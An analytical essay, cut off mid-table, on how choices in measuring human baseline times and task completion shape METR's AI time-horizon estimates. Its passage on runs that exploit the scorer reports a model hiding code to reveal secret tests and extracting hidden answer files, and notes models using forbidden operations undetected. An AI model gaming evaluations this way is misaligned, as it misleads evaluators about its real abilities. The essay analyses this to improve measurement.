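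The slowdown is also a poor guide to late 2026. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but by February 2026 it considered the data unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit of AI too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

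#### Agents that keep notes

AI agents also increasingly start with context. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can read a file of project notes at the start of each session, and some systems can save what they have learned. An agent that has worked on a codebase for weeks and kept good notes is in some ways more like an employee than a new contractor. If the agent has notes and the human doesn't, using the human's time as the baseline overstates how well the agent compares with people.

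Kwa and colleagues anticipated part of this change. Their second reason for forecasting a one-month horizon, besides Ngo's argument, was that new employees begin to finish their training and produce economic value after about a month. An AI that can do month-long tasks might be able to learn about a project as a new employee does, and then do high-context work too. They cite a source that puts training time at a few weeks to more than a year, so a month is near the lower end.

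On this argument, context matters less as horizons grow, because learning about a project is itself a task that the AI can do. If a contractor needs about 80 minutes to get to know METR's repository, that task is far shorter than GPT-6 Astra's horizon. But an agent that keeps no notes has to relearn the project each time, while an employee learns it once. Some context also isn't in the code, such as what the organization wants or why it rejected an earlier design.

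Notes also help only if the agent uses them. In one of METR's 2025 tasks, agents were told in the instructions that a local file described the interface they had to use. Even the agents that succeeded typically began by guessing how the interface worked, and read the file only after getting an error. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be better at looking for information. A fair comparison with an agent that reads notes would time a person who had the same notes, and also count the hours someone spent writing them.

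### Choosing stronger people

If baseliners were faster at every task by the same factor, the horizons would be shorter but the doubling time would not change. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa said top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners, and different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. He thought keeping the conventions consistent mattered more than which ones METR chose.

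Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis in several ways to see how much the choice of people affected the results. One version kept only the baseliners whose ability they were most confident in. Others used either the fastest or the slowest baseline on tasks that had at least two. They describe their results as largely robust to such changes.

These checks can't rule out a difference in who attempts which tasks. ErnestScribbler points out that the doubling time could change if stronger people were working on the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data needed to test this. METR might plausibly give its hardest tasks to its best people, since weaker ones would often fail. The group of people already differs for the shortest tasks, because METR's own employees timed the SWAA tasks while contractors did the longer ones.

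Using stronger people to set the lengths of long tasks could make AI progress look noticeably slower than it was. The horizon went from o3's 110 minutes to about 40 hours in 19 months, doubling every 4.3 months. Suppose the people used for the longest tasks were twice as fast as those used for tasks near 110 minutes. By the slower group's standard, the later horizon would be 80 hours, and the doubling time would fall to 3.5 months.

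For very specialized tasks, such as the one on MD5, it may be hard to say how long an ordinary professional would take. A good programmer who doesn't know the published attacks might need weeks of reading, or might never succeed. METR has to find a specialist to get any time at all, and that time then goes on the same scale as the times for tasks that most software engineers could do. The AI may have read the same papers as the specialist in training, so a specialist is arguably the fairer comparison for this kind of task.

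The start boundary also includes the tools people have. Baseliners on RE-Bench could use AI tools, while METR excluded HCAST attempts that involved AI tools it hadn't allowed. *WeirdML Time Horizons* assumes a median AI researcher working without AI, and notes that AI help would make people faster and so lower the measured horizons. On RE-Bench, where the task length is fixed, AI help raises the pass mark instead.

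Unaided times may also become harder to collect. Developers who turned down METR's productivity trial because they didn't want to work without AI might turn down unaided baselining for the same reason. If METR let baseliners use current AI tools, their times would fall as the tools improved, and the measured horizons would understate progress in AI.

TH2 depends even more on the choice of reference person, because most of its human times are estimates, and the start boundary of an estimate exists only in the estimator's mind. Specialists will give shorter times if they estimate how long they would take themselves than if they imagine a competent newcomer to their field. The SWE-bench Verified annotators had a specific person to imagine, someone with a few hours' knowledge of the code, but on tasks in the annotators' easiest range, METR's contractors still took more than twice the upper limit.

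## Reading, setup and submission time

People working on one of METR's tasks have to read the instructions before they start and work out how to submit their answer before they finish. Any of this time that hardly depends on the task's difficulty is fixed overhead. A few minutes of overhead make little difference to the measured length of a 40-hour project, but they can be most of the measured length of a five-minute task.

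### Which minutes count

METR used a purpose-built web app to time the SWAA tasks, which take people 30 seconds or less. The timer starts after the person has read the general instructions and stops when they choose a response. Kwa and colleagues write that the measured time covers only reading the question and choosing an answer. It excludes gathering context because each task should be a single step.

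Reading can still take up most of that time. In the shell script task described earlier, the question and the four file names come to ten words. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 2.4 seconds to read them, and the whole task takes about three seconds.

People get only one attempt at each multiple-choice question, so they can't save time by guessing repeatedly. On fill-in-the-blank questions, such as completing a word of code, they can keep trying until they are right or decide to skip. METR also shows the AI models a few solved examples before the question, which helps orient them.

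METR needed the web app because its usual system adds from seconds to tens of seconds to each measurement. An extra 10 seconds would turn a 2-second task into a 12-second one, but would make an hour-long task only 0.3% longer.

HCAST baseliners use the usual system, so their times include this delay. METR sets up their computers beforehand with the task's starting code, data and documents, and their times exclude this preparation but include reading. Kwa and colleagues don't say exactly when the HCAST clock starts, but they warn that the times for short tasks include a fixed overhead for reading the instructions. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and can refer to other documents that the person also has to read.

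Setup time counts when setup is the task itself. For example, Kwa and colleagues say a ten-minute task can involve configuring a common open-source package. If METR had installed the same package in advance for a longer task, no one's measured time would include that work.

Every RE-Bench task counts as eight hours, so reading time, like time spent waiting for training runs, can affect only the pass mark. Kwa and colleagues don't say whether reading counts towards the eight hours. A few minutes of reading probably matter little, since the people whose scores set the pass mark worked for anywhere from seven to nine hours.

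METR has also used a clock that counts only "active human time". In its pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight active hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, a task very similar to one in RE-Bench. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 active hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The speed-up could have been different if the clock had also run while people waited for the AI or the script.

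### The review of 50 recordings

In the 50 recordings that METR staff watched, people working on 5-to-15-minute tasks spent 25 to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit.

People spent over a quarter of the total time reminding themselves of relevant information. This time probably grows with the length of the task, because a longer task usually involves more tools and techniques to look up.

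The overhead probably depends on how long a task's instructions are, how many documents they refer to and how unusual the required format is. A constant overhead of 3 minutes and 45 seconds would match METR's range exactly, at 75% of a five-minute task and 25% of a 15-minute one, but it can't apply to every task because some HCAST tasks take only a minute or two in total. Kwa and colleagues give only the overall range, and they describe the review as a small survey.

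It's debatable how much of this time should count. An employee fixing a small bug also has to read the request, so reading is a normal part of the job. Nobody outside METR needs to learn its submission system, though, and a baseliner presumably gets faster at using it after a few tasks. The 25 to 75% range includes both the reading time and the time spent learning the system.

People have good reason to be careful about submitting, because submitting too early is one of the few single mistakes that HCAST tasks penalize. AI agents were often less careful. In half of the 32 failed o1 attempts that METR examined, the model abandoned the task partway through and submitted an answer that was nonsensical or that it hadn't checked.

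### Work left out on both sides

In an ordinary job, a person may have to find the right files, install software and work out what the client wants. METR's task designers do this before the baseliner starts. They write the instructions, gather the files, build the computer environment and write a program to score the result. Someone also completes each task at least once to confirm that it's possible, but METR leaves these attempts out of its baseline figures.

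David Rein said on AXRP that creating the tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of the research, more so than paying people to attempt them. Using tasks from real work makes this easier, but METR still has to adapt them to its own system.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR changed the definitions of 40 existing tasks for the new collection. METR usually changed or removed a task because its description was confusing, it was easy to cheat on, or its scoring contained an error. For 27 of the 40, METR kept the old human time. If the new description is clearer, people might now finish sooner, and the old time would be slightly too long.

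The AI also gets help from METR staff that isn't counted as part of the task. Before evaluating a model, METR chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages how it interacts with the task. Staff try the model on a small, separate set of tasks and adjust the scaffold to fix failures caused by the setup rather than the model. They then start about 1,000 runs. In theory these take a day, but staff often have to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Including the checks for cheating, an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

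For the 2025 paper, scaffold work for o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet took two to three weeks of an engineer's time per model. At 40 hours a week, that is 28 to 42 minutes for each of the 170 tasks, about the same as o1's 39-minute horizon. Adding this time to the length of every task would be wrong because work on a scaffold, like training a new employee, helps with any number of later tasks.

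Unequal preparation is a bigger problem for comparing models. The other models in the paper used the same scaffolds with at most minor changes, and Kwa and colleagues say the effort put into getting good performance from a model can make a very large difference. Some models may therefore have been more capable than their measured horizons suggest.

METR got some evidence on this when it moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It ran five models on the original tasks with both systems. The human times were the same, but the horizons were not:

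| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | +5% |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | −7% |

Much of this variation could be chance. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different scores on the two systems, and both did better with Vivaria. METR thinks these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. METR also compared three models on the new task collection and found very similar horizons with either system.

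### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Tasks hardly get more difficult for AI systems as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Fixed overhead might help explain this, because it makes measured time a less accurate guide to the work involved in short tasks.

Drew Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch by replacing METR's straight line with a flexible curve:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

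Here p is an AI's chance of success on a task of length t, and α is the AI's ability. The function f converts human time into difficulty, and β sets how strongly difficulty affects success. f and β are the same for every AI. In METR's version f is a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian require only that it never decrease.

They also fitted a more detailed model, which gives every task its own difficulty and uses human time to predict it. It accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family, and for the fact that an AI's repeated attempts at a task tend to turn out the same way.

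To test both models, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results after fitting the models to the other four. Both models were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these AIs' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) had called this relatively unlikely.

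Nguyen and Fithian don't give a cause for the flat stretch, and their analysis assumes that METR measured human time well. Fixed overhead is therefore only a hypothesized cause, and it is hard to reconcile with METR's own figures.

If the overhead were the same for every task, it would have the opposite effect. With 3.75 minutes of overhead, a five-minute task contains 1.25 minutes of real work and a 15-minute task contains 11.25. The measured time triples while the real work grows ninefold, so difficulty for AIs should rise unusually fast with measured time.

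Overhead can flatten the curve only if it varies between tasks for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. Suppose two tasks each contain 3 minutes and 45 seconds of real work. If overhead takes up 25% of the total time on one and 75% on the other, their measured lengths are 5 and 15 minutes. The two tasks might be equally hard for an AI that reads the instructions in seconds.

Even this extreme case accounts for only a threefold difference in human time, whereas the flat stretch covers a fifteenfold one. The effect would be much smaller in a more typical case, where the real work is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a fifteenfold range and the share of overhead varies evenly between 25 and 75% regardless of the task. Difficulty would then rise with measured time only about 13% more slowly than it would without overhead. So overhead of the size METR observed probably explains at most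 a small part of the flat stretch.

Errors in the human times could have a similar effect. METR typically has about four human attempts per task, and for 29% of tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead of measured times. The mix of tasks could also matter, because a two-minute Wikipedia search and a 20-minute programming task require different skills, and the search may not be much easier for an AI.

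Another possibility is that early agents had problems that affected short and long tasks alike. Of 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 involved repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. An agent that gets stuck in this way can fail a three-minute task as easily as a 20-minute one. The straight line fits worst for AIs from the GPT-4 era, as we would expect if this were the cause. But those AIs also have horizons in or near the flat stretch, so their results would show the flat stretch most clearly whatever its cause.

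METR could test the overhead hypothesis directly by using its recordings to subtract reading and submission time from each baseline, then refitting the curve.

### The jump between SWAA and HCAST

Kwa and colleagues found that their curve fitted fairly well except for a jump in success rates between HCAST and SWAA, where the AIs did much better. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 1% of its HCAST attempts and 95% of its SWAA attempts, and the first version of GPT-4 succeeded in 23% and 98%. HCAST's longer tasks explain much of the difference, but the jump remains after accounting for length.

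The difference in timer rules should make the jump smaller, so it doesn't seem to explain it. HCAST times include overhead that SWAA times leave out, so an HCAST task looks longer than the work in it, and AIs should do better than its measured length suggests. If two minutes of a three-minute HCAST task are overhead, removing them would make it a one-minute task with the same AI success rate. The drop from SWAA would then be even more abrupt.

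A more likely cause is the difference in how the AIs take the two kinds of task. On SWAA, a model only has to answer a question, but on HCAST it has to run commands, respond to the results and submit its work. GPT-3 often couldn't write a command in the required format. Rein said on AXRP that GPT-2 fails completely in this kind of setup, so METR had to test it by a different method. For the paper, METR gave GPT-2 a score of zero on all HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

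The choice of SWAA questions may contribute a little. METR removed five of the original 71 because more than one baseliner had failed them, which may have made the set easier for AIs too. Some of the remaining questions are multiple-choice, and a model has a 25% chance of guessing the answer, though Kwa and colleagues say that ignoring this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

There is also little data near the boundary. METR concentrated on tasks of 2 to 15 seconds for SWAA, while most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so task length and format change almost together. To separate their effects, METR could put the SWAA questions into the HCAST environment, where an agent would have to open a file to find the question and run a command to submit its answer. If success rates fell sharply on the same questions, the format would explain much of the jump.

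## When the work counts as finished

A programmer fixing a bug could stop the clock when the fix seems to work, when it passes the project's tests, or when a colleague agrees to merge it. Evaluators have to choose one of these moments for the human and decide what standard the AI's work must meet. The two choices should match, but they don't always.

### Possible end boundaries

From the loosest rule to the strictest, the work could count as finished when:

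1. the person submits it, whatever its quality
2. an automatic scorer, meaning a program that checks the result, passes it
3. a reviewer, such as the project's maintainer, would accept it as it stands
4. a reviewer has accepted it after asking for revisions, with the time for those revisions included
5. it has held up in use for some time without rework, which is correction after someone handed the work in as finished.

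SWAA and HCAST use automatic scoring, and METR counts a person's time only if their submission passes. On RE-Bench, people stop when their eight hours are up, and the pass mark comes from their scores. For METR's five internal issues, maintainers reviewed the solutions.

SWE-bench Verified scores the AI's work automatically. According to Epoch AI, a research group, a program applies the AI's patch (its proposed change to the code) and runs two sets of tests. One set should pass only once the issue is fixed, and the other should pass both before and after the fix.

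METR's November 2026 update relied partly on people's judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. They found none of the models' designs useful. None of these rules requires checking whether the work holds up in use, so a fault that appears three months later doesn't change whether the task counts as finished.

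An automatic scorer is usually more lenient than a reviewer, but not always. OpenAI points out that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because their authors wrote them to check one particular fix rather than any valid one. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are incorrect, ambiguous or impossible.

A stricter end boundary affects the time horizon in two opposing ways. People need longer, which raises the horizon, and the AI succeeds less often, which lowers it. Rearranging METR's curve for tasks of a single length shows how the two combine:

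log₂ h = log₂ t + ln(p/(1 − p))/β

Suppose an agent passes automatic scoring on half of one-hour tasks, so its horizon is one hour. Suppose also that meeting a reviewer's standard adds 30 minutes to the human time and cuts the agent's success rate to 25%. With β = 0.6, the horizon falls to about 25 minutes. If the evaluator applied the stricter standard only to the agent and left the human time at one hour, the horizon would fall to 17 minutes.

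### Time taken and time given

HCAST measures how long people take to reach a set standard, while RE-Bench fixes the time and measures how good the work is at the end. This difference hardly matters for some tasks, but for others it determines how long the task is.

Suppose a task is to make a program run faster, and people average 80 points after two hours, 82 after four and 84 after eight. Under RE-Bench's rule, this is an eight-hour task with a pass mark of 84. Under HCAST's rule, it's a two-hour task if the designer asks for 80 points and an eight-hour task if the designer asks for 84.

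By contrast, a task to find a fault leaves nothing to improve once the fault is found. If people typically find it after four hours, HCAST's rule makes this task twice as long as the optimization task with a target of 80, but half as long as the one with a target of 84. RE-Bench's rule makes both tasks eight hours long, although people would have nothing to do for half of the fault-finding task.

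In its pilot study with the fine-tuning script, METR converted a difference in quality into a difference in time. It gave everyone the same amount of time, then looked up when the people using Fable 5 had reached the other group's final quality.

The two rules also set different standards for the AI. Because RE-Bench's pass mark is an average, roughly half of the people who work for about eight hours will miss it, unless the scores are very lopsided. An AI that passes half the time is therefore about as good as a typical expert with eight hours. On HCAST, an AI that passes half of all eight-hour tasks does half the time what the successful people did every time. (What to do about the people who never reached the target is a separate problem.)

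In 2023, Richard Ngo proposed defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a month-long comparison between an AI and knowledgeable people. The comparison is based on the time given for the work. It can handle work with no natural end, such as a research program, because it only requires comparing what the people and the AI have produced, but someone has to judge which output is better.

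Kwa and colleagues said they were forecasting a one-month horizon on software tasks, not Ngo's one-month AGI. They made this distinction because their tasks covered a narrow range. The two also differ in what counts as finishing a task, since the horizon requires a model to reach a fixed target half the time and Ngo's AGI has to do better than most people.

### Pay, targets and checking

HCAST baseliners know the target score, so they have no reason to keep improving their work once they reach it. RE-Bench baseliners try to get the highest score they can, so they have a reason to use all eight hours.

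How people are paid can also affect when they stop working. According to Nathan Witkin's critique in Transformer, HCAST's human baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus a success bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest baseliner also got a speed bonus of the full hourly rate times that average. Witkin argues that most baseliners had little chance of the speed bonus and earned more by going slowly, so the measured times are too long.

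Someone with another paid task waiting earns more by finishing quickly. At $100 an hour, on a task that takes four hours on average, the success bonus is $200. A person who succeeds in three hours without being the fastest earns $500, or $167 an hour. A person who succeeds in five hours earns $700, but only $140 an hour. Taking longer pays better only for someone with no other paid work to go to.

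By contrast, Kwa and colleagues write that the payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early so that they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. This is some evidence against Witkin's account, but it concerns failed attempts, and people who could see they would succeed may still have taken their time. Paying some people by the hour and others a flat fee for the same tasks would settle the question.

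Submitting too early can fail an HCAST task, so a careful person checks the work first, and the checking time counts. If someone has a working program after 40 minutes and tests it for another 20, the baseline is 60 minutes. Someone who submits the program without testing it gets a time of 40 minutes if it works. If it doesn't, METR leaves the attempt out when calculating the task's length. Submitting unchecked work can therefore only shorten a task's measured length.

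How much checking is normal depends on the job. A programmer whose colleagues review everything may check less than a baseliner with a bonus at stake, and a programmer who maintains a payment system probably checks far more. METR's review of 50 recordings gave figures for reading instructions and looking things up, but not for checking.

An AI agent loses much less by checking its work, because its own working time doesn't enter the horizon. METR limits each run by time and by tokens, the units of text a model processes, but within those limits an agent can test its program any number of times. In 2025, agents often failed to do so. For example, o1 made many submissions without checking them.

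### Passing the tests without being ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with a full review of the same work. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis. Human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, or 1.3 hours on average. The maintainer who resolved each issue had also written tests for it, which METR hid from the agent.

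The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR researchers then reviewed one randomly chosen attempt at each of 15 issues, skipping the other three for lack of time. Four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
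| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Every attempt had at least three of these problems. In one, the agent wrote a function that cuts text into pieces without splitting an emoji. It passed all 26 tests and did the same thing as the maintainer's version. But the code was wordy, didn't use an existing function that would have helped, and lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it.

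The average estimate was 42 minutes for all 15 attempts and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the other 11. Twenty-six minutes is a third of the 1.3 hours a maintainer took on average to do the whole job. METR describes the estimates as very rough. Its researchers made them by comparing the agent's work with the human version, neither of which they had written themselves.

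Four passing attempts are too few to show how often such work is ready to merge. If the true rate were 40%, there would still be about a 13% chance that none of the four was ready. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and METR used a basic agent.

The agent also had to discover some of the requirements itself. METR told it to test its solution and run the project's formatting checks, but didn't mention documentation. The maintainers already knew what their projects required, so part of the gap comes from the agent having less context rather than from where the task is taken to end.

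### Would maintainers merge the patches?

A larger study by METR (2026) used real maintainers and smaller changes. The human patches averaged about 17 lines, compared with over 500 in the earlier study. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI patches. The study covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

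For the main comparison, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The maintainers reviewed the patches as they normally would, except that they couldn't run the projects' automatic checks and METR told them not to require new tests.

Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

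Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate on average, and the unadjusted rate was 35 points below. Some of the rejected patches only had poor style, but others didn't solve the issue at all or broke other code. The tests rarely seemed to reject valid work. When maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues, they found valid work for only one.

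METR also calculated 50% horizons under both standards, using SWE-bench Verified's estimates of human time:

| Model | Passes the tests | Maintainer would merge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

The choice of what counts as finished changes the models' ranking as well as the length of their time horizons. GPT-5 ranks second when judged by the tests but ties for last when judged by the maintainers' decisions, which fits METR's finding that its code quality was much worse than the Anthropic models'. The exact horizons in minutes are unreliable because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths and some of the 50% horizons fall outside it.

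The study can't show whether the choice of standard changes the trend. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test pass rate.

These models are now old, but newer ones also struggle to satisfy reviewers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

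There is reason to expect some gap to remain. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa pointed out that AI companies can train models on anything a program can score. Models therefore get a lot of practice at satisfying automatic scorers, so it's hard to design an automatically scored task that doesn't overestimate their performance in real work. However, in 2025 METR saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet make decent progress on documentation and tests, and thought these skills might be improving as fast as the others, even though they lagged behind them.

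### Human work needs revision too

Human developers usually get comments on a patch and revise it before anyone merges it, but the AI models had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the rejections of the models' patches as evidence of a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

The 68% acceptance rate isn't a fair comparison for the AI patches either, because it comes from finished human work that had already been through review. People's first drafts would probably be accepted less often. On METR's internal issues, one of the four contractor solutions still needed changes before anyone could merge it. A fairer study would compare first drafts from people and AIs, or let both revise and measure the total time to an accepted patch.

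It also matters whether the people being timed had to meet the same standard as the AI. On HCAST they did. A baseliner's program only had to reach the target score, so it could be as untidy as the AI's. The comparison is fair in this respect, although many employers would require a higher standard.

The 2025 study applied different standards to the maintainers' times and the success rate. Maintainers took an average of 1.3 hours to resolve the issues to their projects' standards, but the 38% success rate counted any solution that passed the tests. Under METR's curve with β = 0.6, those two numbers imply a horizon of about 44 minutes. If a third of the maintainers' time went on documentation, tests and tidying, counting only the time until the code worked would reduce the average to 52 minutes and the horizon to about 30 minutes.

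The merge study had the opposite problem. SWE-bench Verified's annotators estimated how long it would take to solve each issue, but the AI's patch had to be good enough to merge. If a mergeable patch takes people 1.5 times as long as one that only solves the issue, as the 2025 fix times loosely suggest, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rises from 8 minutes to 12.

METR also doesn't mention adjusting the horizon calculation for the 68% acceptance rate of finished human patches. Without that adjustment, a model needs a 50% acceptance rate on tasks at its horizon. Requiring half the human rate, 34%, would roughly double the horizon again, to about 26 minutes. That is about half of the 50 minutes measured using the tests, compared with the original sixfold gap. Both corrections are rough, and the first relies on four attempts in different projects.

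### Runs that exploit the scorer

An AI agent can also pass an automatic scorer without doing the work. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

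METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review these runs and decide whether to change the automatic scores. The reviewers check how the agent got its result, not whether a maintainer would want it.

How an evaluator scores cheating can change the horizon considerably. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at four-hour tasks. It succeeds four times without cheating, fails four times without cheating, and passes twice by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as successes, 50% if the evaluator drops them, and 40% if they count as failures. With β = 0.6, the corresponding horizons are about 6.4, 4 and 2.5 hours. METR said its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

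Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense if the horizon is meant to describe what an agent will do when given a task. But an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly, so the result can understate its ability. Dropping the run avoids assuming that the agent would have failed, but it also removes more attempts from the tasks where cheating is easiest, and those tasks may not be typical of the rest.

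METR handles rule-breaking by people differently. It discards those attempts instead of rescoring them.

Some rule-breaking is hard for a program to detect. One RE-Bench task is to build a language model without certain standard operations, such as division. Kwa and colleagues found that AI models sometimes used the forbidden operations indirectly, in ways the automatic scorer couldn't detect, though this didn't meaningfully affect their results.

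## Failed attempts and estimated lengths

Some baseliners run out of time, hand in something wrong or give up. METR still has to give every task a length, including some for which it has no successful attempt.

Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful HCAST baselines out of about 460 attempts, or 62%. The rest failed or had other problems, such as people using AI tools that METR hadn't allowed. On the very short SWAA tasks, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%, so failure is mainly a problem for longer tasks.

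METR removed SWAA questions that more than one person had failed, but it keeps such tasks in HCAST and ignores the failed attempts. If only one person in five succeeds, that person's time becomes the task's length, and if nobody succeeds, a researcher estimates it. One lucky attempt could therefore set a task's length at three hours when a researcher would have estimated ten.

### Why METR counts only successes

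Kwa and colleagues give a practical reason and a principled one for leaving failed attempts out of their length estimates. To use failures properly, METR would need to know how the chance of success on each task rises with the time people spend, and it would have to pay for many more baselines to find out. The principled reason is that many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to AI models. Some lacked the expertise for the task, and others stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted.

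The bonuses that Witkin describes also gave people a reason to give up early. Suppose someone paid $100 an hour has spent two hours on a task that takes six hours on average, and they think they have a 20% chance of succeeding. The success bonus is $300, so working the remaining four hours is worth $400 in hourly pay plus $60 in expected bonus, or $115 an hour. If they switch to one-hour tasks that they get right 90% of the time, they can expect $145 an hour.

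METR ignores attempts that people gave up on, but it counts an attempt as a failure when an AI model gives up, as o1 did in half of the failed attempts that METR examined. The difference is partly fair, because a person may leave for better-paid work, which tells us little about how hard the task was, and o1 had no such reason to quit. But some of the people presumably gave up because they were stuck.

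Kwa and colleagues accept that counting only successes makes the estimated task lengths too short and so understates what the models can do. They think the problem is worse if people fail for reasons that also affect AI, for example because a task requires guessing. Suppose the instructions for a task have two equally plausible readings, and the scorer accepts only one. Half the people choose the wrong reading and fail, while the others finish in an hour, so METR records a one-hour task. An AI that does the work perfectly would still fail half the time, so on tasks like this it would seem to have a one-hour horizon, however capable it was.

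### What an unfinished attempt can show

A failed attempt can still provide information about a task's length. If someone works for eight hours without finishing, the task would have taken that person more than eight hours. Statisticians call such an attempt censored. They analyze censored data with methods called survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

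Suppose two people finish a task in 3 and 5 hours, and a third stops after 8 hours without finishing. METR leaves out the third person and estimates the task's length as √(3 × 5), or 3.9 hours. Counting the third person as finishing at 8 hours raises the estimate to 4.9 hours, which must still be too low because that person hadn't finished by then.

Survival analysis looks for the typical time, m, that makes all three results most likely taken together. It does this by maximizing

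L(m) = f(3) · f(5) · (1 − F(8))

- f(3) and f(5) are the probability densities of finishing at 3 and 5 hours.
- F(8) is the probability of finishing within 8 hours, so 1 − F(8) is the probability of needing longer.
- f and F both depend on m.

To calculate L, we need to know how people's times are distributed and how widely they vary. Kwa and colleagues found that baseline times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. ErnestScribbler used a between-person spread of 2.3. If we treat that as one standard deviation, about two thirds of people take between m/2.3 and 2.3m, and the best value of m is about 6 hours.

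An employer might prefer the simpler calculation of dividing the total hours worked by the number of finished jobs. The three people worked for 16 hours in total and finished the job twice, which gives 8 hours of work per finished job.

| Rule | Length of the task |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts only (METR) | 3.9 hours |
| Count the 8-hour attempt as finished | 4.9 hours |
| Survival analysis | 6 hours |
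| Hours worked per finished job | 8 hours |

If the third person had given up after 20 minutes, survival analysis would give 3.9 hours, the same as METR's rule. Nearly everyone needs more than 20 minutes for a task like this, so stopping that early adds almost no information. METR could therefore include people who left early for better-paid work without distorting the result much.

A bigger difficulty is that people often stop because they can see they are far from finishing. Standard survival analysis assumes that the people who stop would have taken about as long as those who kept going. If they would have been slower, the estimate is still too short. Someone who lacks essential knowledge might never finish, so there would be no finishing time to estimate. METR would have to decide whether that person belongs to the group whose time it is trying to measure. If a task is supposed to reflect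 a skilled professional's time, there is a good case for excluding that person.

In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa agreed that survival analysis would increase the measured lengths. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. For comparison, Kwa wrote that replacing the geometric mean with the ordinary average would increase average times by about 25%.

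### Why the longest tasks lose the most time

On METR's longer tasks, often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. Kwa and colleagues say the bias is largest for these tasks and that they are less confident in their lengths.

A simple model shows how large the bias could get. It assumes that everyone works until they finish or reach eight hours, and that the times people need are log-normal with the same spread as before. The table compares the time a typical person would need with the length METR would record from successful attempts.

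| Typical person's time | Share who finish within 8 hours | Recorded length |
|---|---|---|
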